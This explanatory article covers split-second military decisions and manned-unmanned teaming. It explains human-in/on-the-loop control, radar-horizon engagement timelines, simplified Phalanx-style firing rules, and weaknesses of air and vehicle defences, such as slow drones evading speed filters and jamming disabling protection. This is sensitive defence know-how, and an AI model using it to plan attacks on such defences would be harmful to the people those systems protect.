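# Split-second decisions and manned-unmanned teaming in military operations

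## What are split-second decisions and manned-unmanned teams?

Some military decisions must be made before a person can understand the situation and act on it. The usual example is a missile closing on a ship, which many armed forces defend against with weapons that fire on their own once a crew has switched them on. In manned-unmanned teaming, a separate development, crewed and uncrewed vehicles work on one mission, and people in the crewed vehicle direct the uncrewed ones or share tasks with them. These teams face split-second decisions when an uncrewed vehicle comes under attack while the person responsible for it is busy, far away or out of radio contact.

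A fighter pilot has two uncrewed jets flying ahead of her, and a sensor on one of them detects a missile launch. A person or software then has to work out what kind of missile it is and which aircraft it is heading for, and decide whether the jets should turn away and whether they should shoot at whatever launched it. The pilot is also flying her own aircraft, the missile may be heading for her, and the enemy may be jamming the radio link she would use to give orders.

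The scene is invented, though the US Air Force has begun to test parts of it. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, and software on board worked out how to follow them, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026). *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the F-22 will be the first crewed aircraft to direct the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside its fighters. A YFQ-44A had already fired an inert missile at a simulated target by mid-July. The Air Force says a human operator decides whether to release any weapon, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). A second design, from General Atomics, had fired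 its own missile at a digital target by the start of December, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The October flight was still some way from the invented scene, because it involved one uncrewed jet in simulated combat rather than two jets under real attack.

### The engagement sequence

An attack takes a series of steps, often called the kill chain. A sensor detects an object, and a person or a computer tracks and identifies it. Someone decides whether to attack. If the decision is to attack, a weapon is fired and travels to the target, and someone checks whether the attack worked.

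Machines already do much of this. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO in the mid-2010s, lists finding, tracking and identifying targets, ranking them, aiming, timing the shot, homing and detonation among the functions that militaries automate. Its example is a pilot attacking an aircraft too distant to see. Automation helps the pilot find and identify the enemy, the pilot decides to engage, and the missile then steers itself. One engagement can therefore involve several degrees of automation. We need to know which steps a machine performs and what a person can do about them, because calling the whole aircraft autonomous or not autonomous tells us little.

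People describe the relationship between a person and a machine in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the machine waits for approval before each engagement. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself but the person can watch and interrupt it. A person is out of the loop if the machine acts by itself and nobody can interrupt it.

A weapon with a person in the loop does not fire unless she approves it, whereas a weapon with a person on the loop fires unless she stops it. This difference matters when she is busy or has not yet understood what she is looking at. If she needs ten seconds to understand the situation and the weapon she supervises finishes its work in five, she can stop it only by acting before then. Her control therefore depends on the time available as well as her formal place in the loop.

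None of this depends on how sophisticated the machine is. Williams and Scharre point out that a mine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches, and that both leave the human out of the loop once someone has activated them. They differ in the task they perform. A sophisticated system can sift thousands of sensor readings and still wait for a person to approve.

The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it describes future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine cites the speed of future warfare as one reason for going further, to complete autonomy. The passage comes from a chapter about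 the future, and a Pentagon official who was asked about it said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The most widely cited definitions of these weapons come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. This section uses the 2023 version, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update in mid-2026. The directive classifies the weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets.

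A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may do much else by itself. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which needs no further help after launch. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The crew must then fire so that the chosen target is probably the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on, which means the human selection depends partly on good tactics. The operator may also select a particular group, such as a specific formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as any tank of a certain model.

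An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy is an old and fairly clear example. It circles over a wide area, searches for enemy radars, and flies into one that matches its target description. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but they don't choose the specific radar and may not know that it exists.

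An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Examples include systems that defend a base against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds while a crew monitors them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three classes to a person's role: semi-autonomous weapons have a person "in the loop," supervised weapons have a person "on the loop," and autonomous weapons have a person "out of the loop." This scheme is useful but can mislead, because the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons. An "autonomous weapon" in US policy may well have someone watching it who is ready to intervene.

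The same hardware can also belong to different classes, depending on how it is used. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each potential target. If he is right, a drone that could work as an autonomous weapon serves as a semi-autonomous one because its users have chosen to operate it that way. This makes it harder to establish whether a drone acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against retreating forces, without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out strikes.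 Inspecting the drone could show what it is capable of, but not what its users told it to do on the day.

### Three kinds of fast decision

"Split-second decision" covers at least three different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The simplest split-second decision is to shoot down an incoming weapon, such as a rocket. The only alternative is to be hit, and the engagement is too short for a person to respond adequately. Williams and Scharre count at least 30 nations that had deployed or were developing human-supervised systems to defend vehicles, ships and bases against such attacks. Little deliberation is lost, since the question is narrow and the object is already flying towards its target. The main risk is that the system mistakes another object for a rocket.

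A tactical choice is harder to hand over. The pilot in the opening scene may have seconds, or perhaps minutes, to decide whether the jets should retreat, press on, or attack the launcher. More than one answer could be reasonable, and the right one depends on things the sensors don't show, such as how important the mission is and who else is in the area. A person can make this kind of decision well if the information reaches her in time and she has attention to spare, but both conditions may fail in combat.

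A person can also make a decision in advance that a machine carries out later. A commander who launches a Harpy has decided to destroy a certain kind of radar in a certain area, but the weapon may not find one for some time. The engineer who wrote the target description made part of that decision even earlier. Williams and Scharre see this as a change for the military profession, because some control over the choice of specific targets passes from the person on the battlefield to the designers and testers.

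The three overlap more than their names suggest. The crew of a rocket-defence system does not decide about each rocket, but it decided to switch the system on, and somebody decided what the system should treat as a rocket. The system quickly carries out a judgment that people made earlier, when they had time to think. Machines often act on earlier human decisions in this way, which is the main reason it can be misleading to ask whether "the human" or "the machine" took a decision.

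Deciding early lets people think while they have time, but the situation can change before the strike, and the risk grows with the delay. With early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small weapon that can circle before it strikes, the operator gave up control only at the final dive, so there was little time for anything to change. Just Security describes a case with a much longer delay. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes before, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, so it is unclear whether that approval still applies if the drones hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, or who would answer for a mistaken strike.

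### What makes a team

*Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, a paper by Brewer, Cerame and colleagues on the US Army's robotic Wingman vehicles, defines teaming as the "synchronization of Soldiers, manned and unmanned vehicles, and sensors" that may improve awareness, lethality and survival. The wording closely follows a 2013 US Army brief, which EMSOPEDIA quotes. The improvements are hopes and need not be part of the definition. "Synchronization" is the useful word, because the vehicles do different things in the same operation and the work of each depends on that of the others.

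Teaming differs from remote piloting, in which an operator who is not aboard actively controls the vehicle. In the October test, the F-22 pilot gave the YFQ-44A tasks, and the software turned them into manoeuvres. This matters because a person already flying one aircraft can hardly fly a second by hand, but it also means that the software makes choices a remote pilot would have made.

A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another while one person directs the whole group at the mission level. A swarm can be part of a manned-unmanned team if a crewed vehicle works with it, but it can also operate with no crewed vehicle nearby. A team doesn't have to include a swarm, because two vehicles are enough.

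A guided missile makes a one-way flight towards a target, while an uncrewed teammate can scout, carry sensors, take new orders mid-mission and return. It may also carry guided missiles, in which case a pilot directs the uncrewed jet, the jet launches a missile, and the missile homes in on the target. The weapon classes apply to the attack, so a jet is not an autonomous weapon just because it chooses its own route. Weapons like the Harpy fall between missiles and uncrewed teammates because they search for a target as an aircraft can, then fly into it as a missile does.

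### Command, control and the vehicle in front

Command is the authority to give forces their orders, together with responsibility for what they do under those orders. Control is the means of directing them, including the radio links, displays, procedures and software that carry an order to a vehicle and a report back. Soldiers tend to say the two words together, but a commander can lose control without losing command. Jamming can cut off the pilot's control of her two jets within a moment, but it doesn't change the authority under which she sent them or the responsibility that goes with it. Command does not pass to the software when the link fails, because a tool cannot hold authority and robots are, as Williams and Scharre describe them, tools in the hands of those who fight.

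Armies want manned-unmanned teams partly to gain time for decisions. The U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy*, an older plan for robotic and autonomous systems, lists faster enemy action among the problems that such systems should help to solve, along with crowded cities where communications "will be stretched to the breaking point". It expected teams to give leaders time and space to decide. This is plausible for the people in the crewed vehicle, who get earlier warning if a sensor flies ahead of them. The uncrewed vehicle gets less warning because it meets the enemy first, and it depends on a radio link that the enemy has every reason to attack.

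Teams also differ in this respect from the defensive weapons that armed forces already trust to fire by themselves. Williams and Scharre note that the operators of those weapons sit on the same ship, vehicle or base, supervise them in real time, and can physically override them if the software fails. The uncrewed jet has nobody aboard to do this. If it loses contact, it could fly home, keep watching, attack a fixed target that its commanders approved before the mission, or look for new ones. It could also shoot back if fired on. Someone has to decide before take-off which of these it will do.

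## How much time does a person have to decide?

A person's time budget for a decision is the threat's travel time minus the time the defender's equipment needs to respond. The travel time runs from the point where a sensor first detects the threat to the last point where stopping it still helps. The response time covers tracking the threat, preparing a shot and flying an interceptor out to meet it.

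### Where the seconds go

A warship is the best-documented case. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, describes how a computer combines several radar returns into a track, a running estimate of what an object is and where it is going. Most weapons need a more accurate track than ordinary surveillance does, so the radar has to spend extra time on the object before the ship can fire. The crew or the computer also has to establish that the object is a threat and not an airliner or debris. The evidence improves as the object comes closer, so waiting makes the identification more certain but leaves less time to act.

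*SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes how engineers shortened the tracking step for the Ship Self-Defense System, the command system on US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still described the system in that role in its report for 2024. Many surveillance systems declare a track after four detections in seven looks. If a rotating radar looks at each patch of sky every four seconds, the fourth detection comes at least 12 seconds after the first, and a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers almost 11 km in that time. The Ship Self-Defense System has a quick-reaction mode that needs only one to three detections.

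When a system accepts fewer detections, random echoes can look like a missile, and an automatic weapon may fire at one. The engineers wanted false engagements to be "many, many years" apart. They made the system faster mainly by using better measurements. The newer radars measured how fast each object was approaching, and two random echoes rarely show the same speed.

The interceptor also needs time to fly. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman imagine a radar that detects a missile 56 km away and a system that takes 10 seconds to launch an interceptor. If the missile and the interceptor both fly at Mach 1, about 340 metres per second, they meet 26 km from the ship. If the missile flies at Mach 3 and the interceptor still flies at Mach 1, they meet 11 km from the ship.

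### A missile coming over the horizon

A detection range of 56 km is generous for a missile that skims the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides it. The greatest distance at which a radar can see such a missile is roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometres and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The formula comes from simple geometry. From a height h on a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, and engineers usually allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is 4/3 of its real value, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a copy of a chapter from a US Navy handbook, explains. With that larger radius, √(2R) comes to 4.12 in these units. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the formula adds the two distances. Unusual air conditions can carry radar waves further.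 A missile that reflects little radar energy may stay undetected well after it has crossed the horizon.

In another example, a radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile is flying at 5 metres. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives 2 to 5 metres as the normal height for sea-skimming missiles. The radar can first detect this one at about 27.6 km. If the interceptor must hit it at least 5 km from the ship, the missile has 22.6 km to cover before then. The example also assumes that the equipment needs 16 seconds: 10 for the system to react, including forming the track, and 6 for the interceptor to fly 5 km.

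At 300 metres per second, the missile takes about 75 seconds to cover the distance. The equipment uses 16 of those seconds, which leaves a person about 59. At 900 metres per second, the missile takes about 25 seconds and the equipment still uses 16, so the person has about 9. Tripling the missile's speed therefore cuts the person's time to less than a sixth.

These numbers are illustrative but close to published ones. Boord and Hoffman also use 10 seconds for system reaction, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. In its budget documents for 2018, the U.S. Navy allowed less than 30 seconds between the first chance to detect a supersonic sea-skimmer and its impact, compared with about 31 seconds for the faster missile in the example. The main uncertainty is the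 10-second reaction time. If a real system's reaction time already includes an operator's approval, the example counts some human time as machine time.

If four of the faster missiles arrive together and a person must judge them one at a time, that person has about 2 seconds for each. The actual time may be even shorter. Boord and Hoffman treat a simultaneous attack from several directions as the worst case for the timeline, partly because a launcher usually fires its interceptors one after another, which delays the last one.

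A person who uses all the time available also gives up a second shot. Defenders prefer to shoot, look at the result, and shoot again if necessary. According to the National Research Council, as time shrinks they have to fire two interceptors without looking in between, then only one, and in the worst case none. Against the 300-metre-per-second missile in the example, a ship that fires as soon as its system is ready has more than half a minute to check the result and fire again. If a person thinks for all 59 seconds, the ship gets one shot. Against the faster missile, there is no time to look and shoot again even if nobody deliberates. The first interceptor meets the missile about 9 km out. Another shot would need 6 seconds, but the missile is too close after 4.

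Bath gives a simple formula for how much another shot helps. If each shot has a probability p of destroying its target, and the defender gets L shots at each of T missiles, the probability of stopping them all is [1 − (1 − p)^L]^T. With four missiles and a 70% chance per shot, the probability is 24% with one shot at each missile and 69% with two. The formula assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently, which is more plausible when the ship uses different kinds of weapon. But the difference is large enough to explain why a navy may not want an operator to take longer to decide, even when there seems to be time to spare.

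### Rockets and small drones

A rocket flying at 300 metres per second hits a vehicle 100 metres away in about a third of a second. The sensors and the defending weapon also need time to work within that period, so a person has no time to decide.

If a soldier first sees a small drone 300 metres away and it flies towards her at 30 metres per second, she has 10 seconds before it reaches her, minus the time needed to aim and fire. This is about as long as the ship's crew has against the supersonic missile, but the drone is slow, and she has little time only because she noticed it late. If she had seen it at 1 km, she would have had 33 seconds.

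### How fast people react

A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. Choosing between responses takes longer. In an experiment published in 1952, the British psychologist William Edmund Hick timed how quickly people pressed the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, with up to ten lamps. Reaction times grew with each added lamp, but by less each time, and stayed below a second even with ten. In this pattern, which psychologists now call Hick's law, each doubling of the number of options adds roughly the same amount of time.

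By these figures, 2 seconds is enough to press the right button and 9 seconds is plenty, but they come from people who are paying attention, know what each lamp means and have their fingers on the keys. An operator who sees an unexpected track has to work out what it is before she can know which response is right. How long that takes depends on her training, what her screens show, how strange the situation is and what else she is doing. The laboratory times are therefore a minimum, and we can infer little from them about how long she would need to judge well.

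Training can only partly reduce the time a person needs to decide. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, distinguishes quick, practised responses from slow, deliberate reasoning. Practice can speed up the quick responses, up to a point, and a fighter pilot can rehearse a precise reaction until it is almost automatic. Deliberate reasoning can't be sped up in the same way. Devitt notes that psychologists dispute whether thinking divides so neatly into two kinds, but the practical point doesn't depend on it. A crew can learn to recognise a familiar missile within a few seconds, but not to think through a new situation that quickly, because it can't rehearse what nobody has anticipated.

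### Delay on the radio link

A remote operator has less time than someone on the spot, since the picture has to reach her and her order has to travel back. The speed of light sets the minimum delay. A satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator, is about 36,000 km up. A signal from a vehicle to the operator via the satellite travels at least 72,000 km, which takes about 0.24 seconds. Her order takes as long to return, so the round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds, not counting her reaction time. Compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through other networks add further delay.

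A half-second delay is a small part of the 9 seconds available, but it rules out any response to the rocket, which hits the vehicle before an order could arrive even if the operator reacted instantly. The delay depends more on the signal's route than on distance. When a pilot controls an uncrewed jet 100 km away over a direct link, the signal takes about a third of a millisecond each way. As long as the link works, her own workload will delay her far more than the link does.

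### What buys time

The supersonic missile in the example leaves a person 9 seconds to decide. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that figure.

| Change to the example | Radar first sees the missile at | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 km | 9 s |
| Missile flies at 2 m, not 5 m | 24.3 km | 5 s |
| Interceptor is twice as fast | 27.6 km | 12 s |
| System reacts in 5 s, not 10 s | 27.6 km | 14 s |
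| Radar is at 80 m, not 20 m | 46.1 km | 30 s |
| Radar is on an aircraft at 3,000 m above the ship | 235 km | about 4 min |

Faster equipment helps a little, but it can save at most the 16 seconds it uses. Earlier warning helps much more. Boord and Hoffman point out that a radar four times higher has a horizon twice as far away. The total distance in the table doesn't quite double, because the missile's own horizon stays the same. No ordinary ship has room for an 80-metre mast, which is one reason to put the radar on an aircraft and send its data to the ship.

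The last row is a best case because the missile may start from closer than 235 km, and the radar may not be powerful enough to detect it at that range. Boord and Hoffman calculate that, in clear conditions, a radar needs 16 times the power to detect the same object twice as far away. The National Research Council also notes that raising the radar does not make a small radar reflection larger.

A crew can get more warning if the missile flies high before its final approach. Supersonic sea-skimmers often fly higher for much of the journey and drop towards the waves only for the final run, according to TWZ's *Navy Blasts Supersonic Sea Skimming Target With SM-2 Missiles In Impressive Video*. If one cruised at 1,000 metres, the radar in the example would have a line of sight to it from almost 150 km. The ship might lose track of the missile when it dropped, but the crew would already know it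 was coming.

Distance from the attacker matters most on land. A rocket that would arrive in a third of a second from close range takes 1.7 seconds from 500 metres. That is enough time for a driver to react to a warning, but hardly enough to consider whether it is right.

A crew can also do some of the work before the missile appears. Bath describes how a ship stores rules, which the navy calls doctrine, for what evidence identifies a target and how the system should respond. Early intelligence often identifies an approaching object without locating it precisely, so a crew can sometimes think about it before the radar can support a shot. Sorting in advance helps most against a group. If the crew has already decided that anything launched from a certain aircraft is hostile, it can spend 9 seconds on one decision about four missiles instead of 2 seconds on each of four decisions.

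People can go further and give permission beforehand. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, illustrates this with an invented night attack on three amphibious ships. Earlier in the evening, the ships' officers have entered rules for when the self-defence systems may fire. When an aircraft leaves the civilian traffic and launches missiles, the systems alert the officers, who assess the targets, approve the first shots and then let the systems finish the fight automatically. Because they set the rules earlier, the officers can use the seconds they have during the attack for decisions they couldn't make in advance.

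Devitt proposes a formal version called an advance control directive, modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work with a system in trials and simulations, then authorise certain actions under certain conditions. For very fast systems, the simulation would run slowly enough for people to work through each decision. But such a directive covers only what the planners foresaw. Devitt accepts that people aren't morally responsible for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen, and leaves the legal limits for each weapon to be worked out separately. A directive that covers too much would therefore authorise attacks that nobody had really considered.

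### When people could have had longer

Galdorisi and Tangredi write in *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2021) that the speed of warfare often exceeds the brain's ability to make the right decision. The rocket at 100 metres is an example. No extra operator, better screen or clearer chain of command could let a person decide in a third of a second, so a machine has to initiate the shot if the vehicle is to shoot the rocket down.

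In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to Station HYPO, a naval history site, the first missile was launched from 22.5 nautical miles away, about two minutes before impact. The team in the ship's combat information centre had already missed the aircraft's turn towards them. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant contact on the surface. With about a minute left, the officer in charge had the last-ditch defensive gun put on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

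Whitely concludes that ships need systems that react very quickly, even in peacetime. That is reasonable, since a faster system might have saved the ship despite the crew's mistakes. But two minutes is far more than the 9 seconds in the example, and even a radar that detected the missile only for its last 27.6 km would have given the crew about 80 seconds. The crew lost most of their time because they misread what they saw and because someone who received a report didn't pass it on. Better training or a direct line from the lookout to the officer could have saved some of that time.

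Sometimes commanders shorten the time on purpose. In Whitely's fictional attack, the ships operate under strict rules of engagement to avoid starting a fight in a tense region, which leaves them less time to respond. The crew may see an aircraft minutes before they have the evidence the rules require to treat it as hostile. Looser rules would give them more time but would also make them more likely to shoot at someone who meant no harm.

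The four supersonic missiles are harder to classify. A ship that relies on its own radar detects them too late for a person to consider each one, however good the crew. With an aircraft overhead, it might have minutes. Whether a person would have had time to decide therefore depends on choices the navy made long before the attack, such as whether to buy the aircraft and keep one in the air, and how close to a hostile coast to send the ship without one.

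## Which weapons already act faster than people decide, and how do they work?

Weapons that fire at incoming missiles by themselves are old and common. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences and traced the first such system to the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved since then, but the principle has hardly changed. A radar measures an object's position and motion, and a computer compares the measurements with rules that people wrote beforehand. If the object fits the rules, the weapon either fires or waits for the crew's approval.

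### The Phalanx ship gun

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, its search radar picks up a missile about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away. A second radar locks on at about 5 nautical miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km). The second radar tracks both the missile and the bullets, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. The gun stops when the missile vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. It then turns to the next threat, and the computer can handle six at a time.

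A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 18.5 km in about 62 seconds, and the gun fires during the last 12. At 900 metres per second, the approach takes 21 seconds and the gun fires during the last 4. The bullets are fully effective only within about 1.5 km, which the faster missile crosses in less than two seconds.

The computer ignores anything moving away from the ship or flying outside a certain speed range. It also checks the object's course, though published accounts differ on how. According to SIPRI, the object's predicted path must lead to the ship, while NavWeaps says the object only has to be capable of turning and hitting the ship. The looser test is better against a missile that weaves, but it also flags more aircraft that are just passing.

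The crew does most of its work before an attack, when it loads the gun, switches it on, chooses a mode and can adjust the speed limits. In automatic mode the gun then operates on its own, though an operator can override it to break off an attack. In manual mode, according to the training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the computer displays "recommend fire" and the operator fires. The gun doesn't fire if the crew leaves it on standby, as the crew of USS Stark did in 1987. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in about six seconds.

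### One set of firing rules

The rules below simplify the Phalanx tests, and the speed limits and 500-metre margin are invented. The computer goes through the list each time the radar updates its information about an object.

1. If the operator has ordered the gun to hold fire, do not fire.
2. If the object is moving away from the ship, ignore it.
3. If it is flying slower than 100 or faster than 1,200 metres per second, ignore it.
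4. If its present course would take it more than 500 metres from the ship, ignore it.
5. If it is more than 3.7 km away, keep tracking it and return to step 1.
6. If several objects are left, choose the one that will arrive first.
7. In automatic mode, fire until the object disappears or breaks up. In manual mode, recommend firing and wait for the operator.

Suppose a hostile missile is 18.5 km away, flying at 300 metres per second on a course that would take it within 20 metres of the ship. It passes steps 2 to 4, and the computer tracks it for 49 seconds until it is 3.7 km away and the gun fires.

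Suppose a friendly jet is returning from a mission at 200 metres per second, on a course that would take it 300 metres from the ship. The computer applies every rule correctly, but none of the rules concerns whose aircraft it is, so the jet passes the same steps. After 74 seconds the gun fires at the jet, unless the operator orders it to hold fire or the pilot turns away.

A rule that spares any aircraft that correctly answers a coded radio signal would save the jet if the jet's equipment worked. Many larger air-defence systems have this check, called identification friend or foe, but NavWeaps says that the Phalanx does not. The check can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. If no reply comes, the object could be an enemy missile, a civilian aircraft or a friendly jet with a broken transmitter. Crews therefore also load the expected routes of civilian and friendly aircraft into many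 air-defence systems and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. These measures help as long as everyone flies where the crew expects them to.

### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to many weapons, including missiles with a much longer range than the Phalanx. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System*, last updated in 2021, the radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, says the core of the design is reacting quickly and automatically, with little dependence on operators.

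The crew of an Aegis ship sets how much the system does on its own. A US military specification for ship combat systems, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes how people enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the automatic reactions. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. This is sensible because a missile skimming the waves towards the ship leaves only seconds to decide and is hard to mistake for anything else. An aircraft 100 km away may be an airliner, and the crew probably has minutes to find out.

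The Ship Self-Defense System does a similar job on other US ships. Its settings range from only recommending when to use each weapon to firing the weapons, jamming the missile's radar and releasing decoys by itself. The detailed rules for such systems are mostly secret, and SIPRI found too little public information to compare how different crews may use them.

The US Army's Patriot, a land-based missile system, has two modes that clearly show the difference between in the loop and on the loop. In both, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew adds what it knows from other sources and applies its rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering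 psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that his company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, the computer mostly fought the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war, when few other objects would be at that altitude and failing to fire might mean losing a city. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is full of aircraft and the radar picture is harder to interpret. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" in these conditions, because it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

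When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that people can't take a direct part in each step of engaging a ballistic missile, because the process is too complicated and too short. But he objects that the mode is nearly all or nothing, because operators can stop an engagement but have few other ways to influence the computer's choices.

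A crew can also leave Patriot in automatic mode and put its launchers on standby. The system can't fire then, but it will as soon as a launcher returns to ready status and a target fits the rules. An order to ready the launchers can therefore be an order to fire, even if it sounds like preparation. This contributed to one of the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

Some missile-defence systems also predict where a missile will land. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, estimates a rocket's impact point to decide whether to fire an interceptor. This saves interceptors when they are scarce, because a rocket headed for an empty field can be left alone.

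### Active protection for vehicles

An active protection system defends a vehicle against rockets and anti-tank missiles. A sensor, usually a radar, detects the projectile, and a computer works out from its speed and path whether it threatens the vehicle. The system then fires small rockets or a blast of pellets to destroy the projectile or knock it off course. This happens too fast for the crew to take part. Israel's Trophy also calculates where the shooter is, so the crew can respond afterward.

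SIPRI cites an estimate that an active protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. Human reactions are too slow for most ambushes, so all 17 models in SIPRI's survey can carry out the entire engagement on their own.

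The crew can switch the system off but can't usefully supervise individual shots, so it mainly decides whether to have the system on in a particular place. This can be difficult because many systems use explosives that could injure soldiers or civilians near the vehicle. Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in the 2014 Gaza war, when its Merkava tanks carried Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. SIPRI also cites a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in 2014. These results are encouraging, but the two wars also differed in ways unrelated to the tanks' equipment.

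Published details suggest that Trophy shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operator. This keeps a person in charge of whether the system is on, but it also means an enemy could switch off the vehicle's protection by jamming the link.

### What these systems have in common

All of these systems shoot at objects in a limited area around whatever they protect. Their intended targets also move in distinctive ways. Few things other than an anti-tank missile, for example, head for a tank at 300 metres per second. These conditions let engineers replace a difficult judgment with a few measurements. They also help to explain why US policy exempts some defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

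The surroundings matter as well as the target. SIPRI notes that some air defences on ships can also attack fast boats, and suggests that land systems are more limited mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land. Robotic sentry guns resemble the Phalanx mechanically but usually aim at people, and SIPRI found only three models, all from Israel or South Korea. A radar can measure how fast someone is walking towards a border, but the speed doesn't show whether they are a soldier, a smuggler or a lost farmer.

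### Cheap drones and crowded skies

Simple firing rules work less well against small drones because many of them are slow. The table applies the earlier rules to four objects, all on courses that would take them within 500 metres of the ship. The only change is the lower speed limit in step 3.

| Object | Speed | Lower limit of 100 m/s | Lower limit of 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile missile | 300 m/s | Fire | Fire |
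| Friendly jet | 200 m/s | Fire | Fire |
| Friendly helicopter | 60 m/s | Ignore | Fire |
| Attack drone | 40 m/s | Ignore | Fire |

The original speed limit lets the drone through, while the lower one makes the gun shoot at both the drone and the helicopter coming in to land. Any speed limit that lets this gun hit the drone also exposes the helicopter and the jet, so the system needs other evidence, such as a picture. The latest major version of the Phalanx has an infrared camera, which helps it find slow or hovering aircraft and lets an operator look at them.

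An operator has time to examine a single drone, which takes 92 seconds to cover the last 3.7 km at 40 metres per second. If 20 drones arrive together, she has less than 5 seconds for each. A large group of slow drones can therefore leave her nearly as little time as a few supersonic missiles would, and the drones are harder to tell from harmless aircraft. The gun's ammunition is also limited, since a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds of continuous fire at the highest rate.

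Drones have already exposed weaknesses in some air defences. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, cites media reports that Russian-made Pantsir systems in Libya struggled to intercept small, slow drones and that drones destroyed some of them. Drones are now used in much larger numbers. In October 2025 alone, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

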